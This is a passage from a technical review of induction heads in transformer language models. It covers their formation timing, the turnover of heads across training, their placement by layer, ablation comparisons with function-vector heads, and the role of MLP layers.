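Only the paired runs of Olsson and colleagues compare when the circuit forms in otherwise identical models with and without MLP layers. The phase change came in about the same window in both series. Aoyama and colleagues' repeated runs make this result more convincing, because the timing varied little between random starts. If it varied as little in the paired models, a large delay from MLP layers would probably have been visible even with one run per model. A shift of a few hundred million tokens would be easier to miss, since the window is about two billion tokens long.

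Wang, Yu and colleagues also trained a standard two-layer transformer with MLP layers on a small collection of Wikipedia text. The loss reached a plateau, the weights that encode position grew first, and the model left the plateau as the query and key weights grew. This resembles their theory for attention-only models, so the same explanation may hold with MLP layers. But they measured only the overall size of the weights, did not check whether the growing weights belonged to an induction head, and did not train the same model without MLP layers.

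The other proposed effects of MLP layers on timing are inferences, and they point in different directions:

- Stored associations could delay the circuit by reducing the gradient on tokens that repeat.
- An MLP layer between the two heads could delay it by adding another part that has to develop before the rest is useful. In the toy model with three numbers, a fourth factor would lengthen the plateau.
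- An MLP layer could bring the circuit forward by giving the heads better features to match, as the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small seems to do in the finished model.

The paired runs constrain only the net effect of the MLP layers, so two large effects that cancelled would look the same as no effect. Researchers could separate them by clamping an MLP layer during training. They could hold its output at zero until the circuit has formed, or supply its trained output from the start, and see which intervention shifts the phase change. Singh and colleagues built software that allows this kind of intervention, but they used it only on attention-only models.

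## How far the attention-only account holds in full language models

Olsson and colleagues could not trace an induction head through the weights of a model with MLP layers. In large models, researchers can instead test predictions from the attention-only account. Induction heads should form early, keep their role, come after a previous-token head, and account for much of a model's ability to use its context.

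### Early formation

The largest models that Olsson and colleagues studied have MLP layers and range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Depth, width and the number of heads all increase with model size.

| Layers | Weights outside the embeddings | Numbers per position | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Pairs of heads in different layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 million | 512 | 8 | 32 | 384 |
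| 6 | 42 million | 768 | 12 | 72 | 2,160 |
| 10 | 200 million | 1,280 | 20 | 200 | 18,000 |
| 16 | 810 million | 2,048 | 32 | 512 | 122,880 |
| 24 | 2.7 billion | 3,072 | 48 | 1,152 | 635,904 |
| 40 | 13 billion | 5,120 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,248,000 |

In all six models, the in-context learning score rose to about 0.4 nats early in training, and induction heads appeared at about the same time. But the timing is known much less precisely than in the small models. The researchers saved a snapshot each time the number of training steps doubled, which gives snapshots at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens. Only the last falls within the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens they give for the phase change, so two events a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous.

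They also did not remove any heads from these models. The 40-layer model has 22 times as many heads as the six-layer one, and each run takes about 300 times as much computation, so testing every head would take about 7,000 times as much.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads in published checkpoints of three models with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B have ordinary MLP layers. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains 64 separate MLPs, and each token passes through only eight of them. The test text is random filler containing a token pair A B and, later, a second A. A head passes if, at the second A, it gives B at least 50 times as much attention as a typical other token.

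| Model | Training text | Tokens in full training run | Induction heads present by | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | The Pile | 300 billion | 6 billion tokens | 2% |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM | 3,048 billion | 10 billion tokens | 0.3% |
| OLMoE | DCLM | 5,117 billion | 20 billion tokens | 0.4% |

These dates are upper limits, since the heads could have formed at any time after the previous checkpoint. OLMoE has no published checkpoint before 20 billion tokens. In Pythia 1B, the head that ended training as the strongest induction head gave the right token only 4 times the typical attention after 1.1 billion tokens, but 172 times after 6.3 billion. This fits Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which implies that induction heads in the Pythia models should start to form at about 0.8 billion tokens.

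When induction heads form in OLMo depends on the criterion. Xu dates the first appearance of induction to 10 billion tokens, but one of the final heads already passes the test at 2 billion, the earliest checkpoint, and three heads pass together only at 23 billion. All of these points fall within the first 1% of the training run, so early formation is the part of the attention-only account that carries over best.

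### Whether the same heads keep the job

Xu also tested every head at every checkpoint and found that the induction heads at the end of training are mostly not the ones that formed first. Of all the heads that passed the test either when the circuit formed or at the end of training, 33% passed both times in Pythia 1B and OLMo, and 29% did in OLMoE. This overlap stayed between 20% and 50% when Xu made the test stricter or more lenient.

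OLMo only gained induction heads, but the other two models also lost strong ones. OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at 20 billion tokens gave the right token 165 and 156 times the typical attention, but these figures fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. Another OLMoE head rose from 25 to 165.

A head that no longer attends like an induction head might still help with induction. To test this, Xu set groups of heads to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the right token in the random text. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

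| Heads removed | When the circuit formed | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B: heads that lost the induction pattern | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| OLMoE: heads that lost the induction pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: one of these, now attending mostly to the first token | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: another of these, now attending to earlier copies of the current token | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: a head that always attended to earlier copies and never did induction | – | −3.2 |

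Whether a lost head still matters depends on what it does next. All of Pythia's lost heads became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text, and they no longer mattered for induction. OLMoE's two strongest lost heads became duplicate-token heads, and the one that Xu removed on its own still mattered.

The last row of the table is the most informative, because the attention-only circuit does not include a duplicate-token head. Xu treats finding the earlier copy of the current token as a step of induction. In Redwood's two-layer attention-only model, heads that attend to copies of the current token also helped, by adding information to the induction heads' queries. The duplicate-token heads in OLMoE could work the same way, but Xu did not trace where their output goes.

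At the end of training, the models predicted the right token only 4–5% of the time. Removing Pythia's early heads had lowered its accuracy by 10 points, so its accuracy must have been at least 10% when the circuit formed. Pythia therefore seems to have become worse at this test during training. It may have learned not to rely on a single match in random text, as the entropy neurons in GPT-2 small would suggest. Each model also comes from a single training run, so another run might lose different heads.

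In the 1B models, the heads doing the induction had changed by the end of training, so the constant in-context learning score is weaker evidence than it looks that the source of in-context learning stayed the same. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had a stronger case for induction heads producing most in-context learning during the phase change than at the end of training.

### Where the heads sit

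In the attention-only models, induction heads formed in the last layer, but in the small models with MLP layers, they formed in the second-to-last layer once the models had five or six layers. This trend seems to continue in deeper models, since most induction heads in the 24- and 40-layer models of Olsson and colleagues are in the first half of the layers.

Other models fit this only loosely. Of the ten final induction heads Xu lists for the three 16-layer models, seven are in the first eight layers. Two are in the thirteenth layer, well past the first half but also well before the end. Tom Lieberum, whose replication appears with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, found possible induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models mostly from the middle layers onwards.

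Placement also depends on how a model acquired its layers. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-layer model of 3 billion parameters in the usual way and a second one by depth growth, starting from four layers. At intervals during training, they duplicated four of the second model's central layers, weights included, and let the copies train independently, repeating this until the model had 36 layers. They trained both models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

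The researchers traced the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads back through these duplications to four heads in the original four layers. Ten of the twelve descend from just two of those heads, which already matched prefixes well before the first duplication. Copies of the same head are separated by multiples of four layers, from the early layers far into the later ones. The model trained in the usual way has no such pattern.

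The two finished models have the same depth, width and kind of MLP layers, so only the training method can explain the difference. An induction head may be deep in a model because a copying step put it there, not because the later layers needed it. This is a reason not to read much into the one-layer shift in the small models with MLP layers, although those models were not grown.

Kapl and colleagues also trained a looped model, which applies a block of eight layers twice with the same weights. Strong induction heads appear in both passes, which is to some extent inevitable because the passes share weights.

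### GPT-2's second mechanism

Olsson and colleagues describe evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use positional encodings instead of a previous-token head. A head in an earlier layer attends to the previous copy of the current token and copies its positional encoding to the current position. The induction head then shifts that encoding forward by one and uses it as a query, so it attends to the token after the previous copy. Anthropic's models can't do this because they keep positions out of the residual stream, so the difference isn't due to MLP layers. GPT-2 small also has the standard circuit, which uses a previous-token head.

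### Heads that do more than copy

The best argument that induction heads matter more in large models than their definition suggests comes from three heads in the 40-layer model. All three meet the definition on random tokens, but on ordinary or structured text two of them seem to do something quite different from copying.

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
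| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

(Olsson and colleagues give the pattern-matching head's layer as 8 in their list of scores but as 26 in their description of it, so it could be in either half of the model.)

When a sentence appears in English, then French, then German, the translation head attends from the German version to the word in the earlier versions whose meaning should come next. It jumps back and forth where the word order differs. But its copying score is low, and it does not always directly raise the logit of the right German word. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output. If so, the head supplies something like the meaning of the next word, and later attention or MLP layers turn it into German. The two-layer circuit has no such step, since the induction head's output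 goes straight to the logits.

#### A pattern that needs no neurons

For the third head, the researchers wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The label is 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. At each colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on positions in earlier lines of the same category. On "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which shares a word.

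If all four categories were equally common, a head that matched only the colon would match every earlier line and put about 25% of its attention on the right category. So the pattern-matching head must use information about both words, which earlier layers have to move to the colon.

Matching word pairs by category does not itself require MLP layers, because it can be done with a bilinear score, which any attention head can compute. Suppose one feature is 1 for a month and −1 for a colour, and another is 1 for an animal and −1 for a fruit, so "January bird" is (1, 1). Multiplying its features by those of another pair and adding the products gives 2 for "April fish", 0 for "grey bird" and −2 for "blue pear". If the head multiplies these scores by 0.7 before the softmax, and the four category combinations are equally common, 64% of the attention goes to the right combination.

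The two features describe single words, so the embedding could already contain them. An MLP layer might make them cleaner, but this task does not require two words to interact before the comparison, as matching "not bad" with "good" would. The example therefore shows that the circuit extends to categories, but not whether MLP layers are responsible.

#### Copying tokens and copying words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of induction head in large language models. Token-level heads copy one token at a time, as in the attention-only account. Concept-level heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole word. When the researchers removed token-level heads, models tended to paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Concept-level heads mattered for tasks such as translating a word, and their output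 seems to represent the word's meaning independently of the language.

This fits the translation head well. It also strengthens a concern about the definition. The standard test for induction heads uses random tokens, which contain no words, so a head that copies only meaningful words could fail the test and still do much of the copying in ordinary text.

### What removing the heads does in large models

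#### Few-shot accuracy

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-Context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed the small share of attention heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. On abstract pattern tasks, accuracy fell by up to about 32%, close to chance. On language tasks, the models then did little better with worked examples in the prompt than without them.

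*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Yin and Steinhardt, reaches nearly the opposite verdict. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head as a function-vector head, they did the following:

1. They gave the model prompts with ten worked examples of a task and recorded the head's average output.
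2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task.
3. They put the recorded average in place of the head's output on the shuffled prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

In seven of the twelve models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of the heads in its model, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high by function-vector score. Function-vector heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

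The correlation matters when researchers remove many heads. Yin and Steinhardt replaced up to 20% of a model's heads with their average output and tested the model on 19 tasks. Removing the top induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova would expect. But when they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did serious damage. The two groups had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

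So it seems that the earlier results came largely from heads that do both jobs. This reading is reasonable, but the comparison somewhat favors the function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose those heads for their causal effect on few-shot tasks, and the induction heads only for where they attend on random tokens. They tested the heads on different tasks from the ones they used to choose them, which rules out the most obvious circularity. But heads selected for their effect on few-shot prompts still have an advantage on a few-shot test.

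The tasks also matter. In many of them, such as giving the opposite of a word, the answer normally doesn't appear in the prompt, so a head that copies literally has nothing useful to copy. But in the lines about months and animals, the right label usually appears in an earlier line. A test made up of tasks like these would probably favour induction heads more.

#### Falling loss

Yin and Steinhardt also measured how each removal changed the in-context learning score on 10,000 ordinary texts. Here the order reversed.

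| Heads removed, leaving the top 2% of the other kind in place | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on the in-context learning score |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Like removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger than for function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads | Large, and growing with model size | Small |

The evidence still favours induction heads when in-context learning is measured by loss, as Olsson and colleagues measured it, but favours function-vector heads when it means few-shot learning. This only partly supports the original claim, because the advantage of induction heads on the loss measure shrank as models grew, and in the smallest models neither group affected that measure much more than random heads did. The small-model result is surprising, because Olsson and colleagues' small models lost much of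 their score when a single induction head was removed. However, Yin and Steinhardt used a different method, replacing head outputs with averages instead of zeros and leaving in place some heads that do both jobs.

The two measures disagree partly because the in-context learning score is the difference between the losses at two token positions. As a hypothetical example, if removing function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats at both token 50 and token 500, the score does not change. If removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.05 nats at token 50 and 0.20 at token 500, the score drops by 0.15, even though the loss rose less at both positions.

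Kapl and colleagues found something similar in their 3B models when they repeated the comparison and measured the increase in loss at every position in texts of 4,096 tokens. After the first few tokens, the increase from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the increase from removing induction heads started smaller and kept growing with position. Late in the text, function-vector heads still mattered more in the model trained in the usual way, but induction heads came to matter more in the grown and looped models.

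Induction heads and function-vector heads therefore both help with ordinary prediction. Induction heads become more useful when there is more text to search, as the attention-only account predicts. Comparing the models shows that the balance between the two groups also depends on training. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads for few-shot tasks too, although function-vector heads still mattered more for those tasks.

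#### From one kind of head to the other

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, or about 34 billion. Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had first been induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. None of the final induction heads had started as function-vector heads.

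They suggest two explanations. Induction could be an early mechanism that a better one later replaces, or these heads could do several jobs, which spreads out their attention and lowers their induction scores. They lean towards the first, because function-vector heads with low induction scores matter a great deal on their own, which is hard to explain if the heads are useful because they combine several jobs. But the first explanation does not cover the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

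Suppressing induction heads during training would directly test whether function-vector heads can form without them. Until someone does this, the order in which the two appear is only suggestive. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did, and then kept rising. So induction heads might have mattered for few-shot tasks early in training and lost that role later.

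Xu sorted heads in the 1B models by their attention patterns and did not compute function-vector scores, so some of the heads that stopped doing induction may have taken on a task that the study was not set up to detect.

### The case for continuity, and its rival

Olsson and colleagues end their case with an argument from continuity. Their measurements, including the phase change and the paths they plotted from each model's predictions, look similar in models with two to forty layers. They ask where the mechanism changed, if it did change between the small and large models, and why none of their measurements showed it.

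They found another sign of continuity in the speed of learning. The loss falls more slowly in small models than in large ones until about the phase change, and faster afterwards, which suggests that the phase change is a turning point at every size.

The argument has weakened since 2022. Yin and Steinhardt found a change with scale on a measure that Olsson and colleagues did not use. The score Olsson and colleagues used hardly varies with model size, so it was unlikely to reveal a gradual shift from one group of heads to another. Olsson and colleagues themselves advise caution about extrapolating over so many orders of magnitude.

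According to "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", the most convincing rival explanation is that models learn to combine heads in general during the phase change, and induction is only one result. This is more plausible in a large model, which has room for useful combinations that don't fit in a small one. The 40-layer model has 1.25 million pairs of heads in different layers, compared with 144 in a two-layer model, though most of those pairs surely do nothing useful. If other useful pairs formed at the same time as the induction heads, they could account for more of the jump in in-context learning in a large model than induction does, and the training curves would look the same.

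Function-vector heads can't explain the jump in in-context learning, because in the Pythia models they emerge about 30 billion training tokens after the induction heads. They could still explain part of how a fully trained model uses its context. If heads other than induction heads cause the jump, nobody has identified them yet.

The smeared-key experiment let a one-layer model form induction heads. It is the best evidence against the rival explanation, that other combinations of heads account for the improvement, because it made induction easier without directly making other combinations easier. But it only covered models with up to two layers, where few other combinations can form. In a model with hundreds of heads, one could remove all the induction heads just after the phase change and measure how much of the improvement remains.

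### Differences that MLP layers may not explain

Full language models differ from the two-layer attention-only models in many ways besides having MLP layers, so a difference in their induction heads is, by itself, only weak evidence about the effect of MLP layers. The large models of Olsson and colleagues have more layers, wider vectors and more heads, and were trained on improved data. Some of their heads can attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens, a limit that the small models' heads don't have.

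The timing of induction head formation is the easiest case, since Aoyama and colleagues could predict it from the training settings without knowing the model's size. In their runs of a billion tokens, larger batches produced weaker induction heads, and models trained on texts of 16 tokens or fewer formed none. Weak induction heads in a large model could therefore result from its training settings.

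Turnover among induction heads may take more training than the paired small models received. Those models trained for 10 billion tokens, the point at which OLMo's induction heads were just appearing. One of OLMo's final three heads passed the test only at the last checkpoint, after 3,048 billion tokens. Singh and colleagues showed with their image tasks that attention-only models can also abandon a context-based strategy if trained long enough, so a loss of induction heads does not require MLP layers.

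Xu's comparison of OLMo and OLMoE is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of MLP layers at this scale. The two models trained on the same collection of text and differ mainly in that OLMo has ordinary MLP layers and OLMoE has a mixture of experts. OLMoE lost strong induction heads and OLMo did not. But Pythia 1B, which has ordinary MLP layers, lost them too, and what happened to the lost heads varied within OLMoE. Xu concludes that the architecture does not determine whether a head stays useful. It would be hard to conclude more from one run per model.

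For function-vector heads, the size of the attention heads may matter more than the MLP layers. Yin and Steinhardt note that the two models with the highest scores, Pythia 1B and 1.4B, have unusually large heads for models of their size. Their queries and keys have 256 and 128 dimensions respectively, while those of similar models have 64 or 80. Yin and Steinhardt offer this only as a possible explanation, and Llama 2 has low scores despite its 128-dimensional heads.

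The case that MLP layers matter is strongest for abstract matching. They can build features that an attention head can't, and the translation head's output seems to need further processing. But depth alone also helps, because each extra attention layer can gather information from more of the text before an induction head makes its comparison. Even Redwood's two-layer attention-only models matched some words with similar meanings.

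None of these studies includes a deep attention-only model, which would help separate the effect of depth from that of MLP layers. If the 24-layer model that Olsson and colleagues trained were rebuilt at the same width without MLP layers, it would have about 0.9 billion weights outside the embeddings instead of 2.7 billion. If most of its induction heads formed in the last layer, as in the small attention-only models, that would suggest that MLP layers are why these heads form in earlier layers of ordinary models. If they formed in the first half of the layers, depth would be the better explanation.
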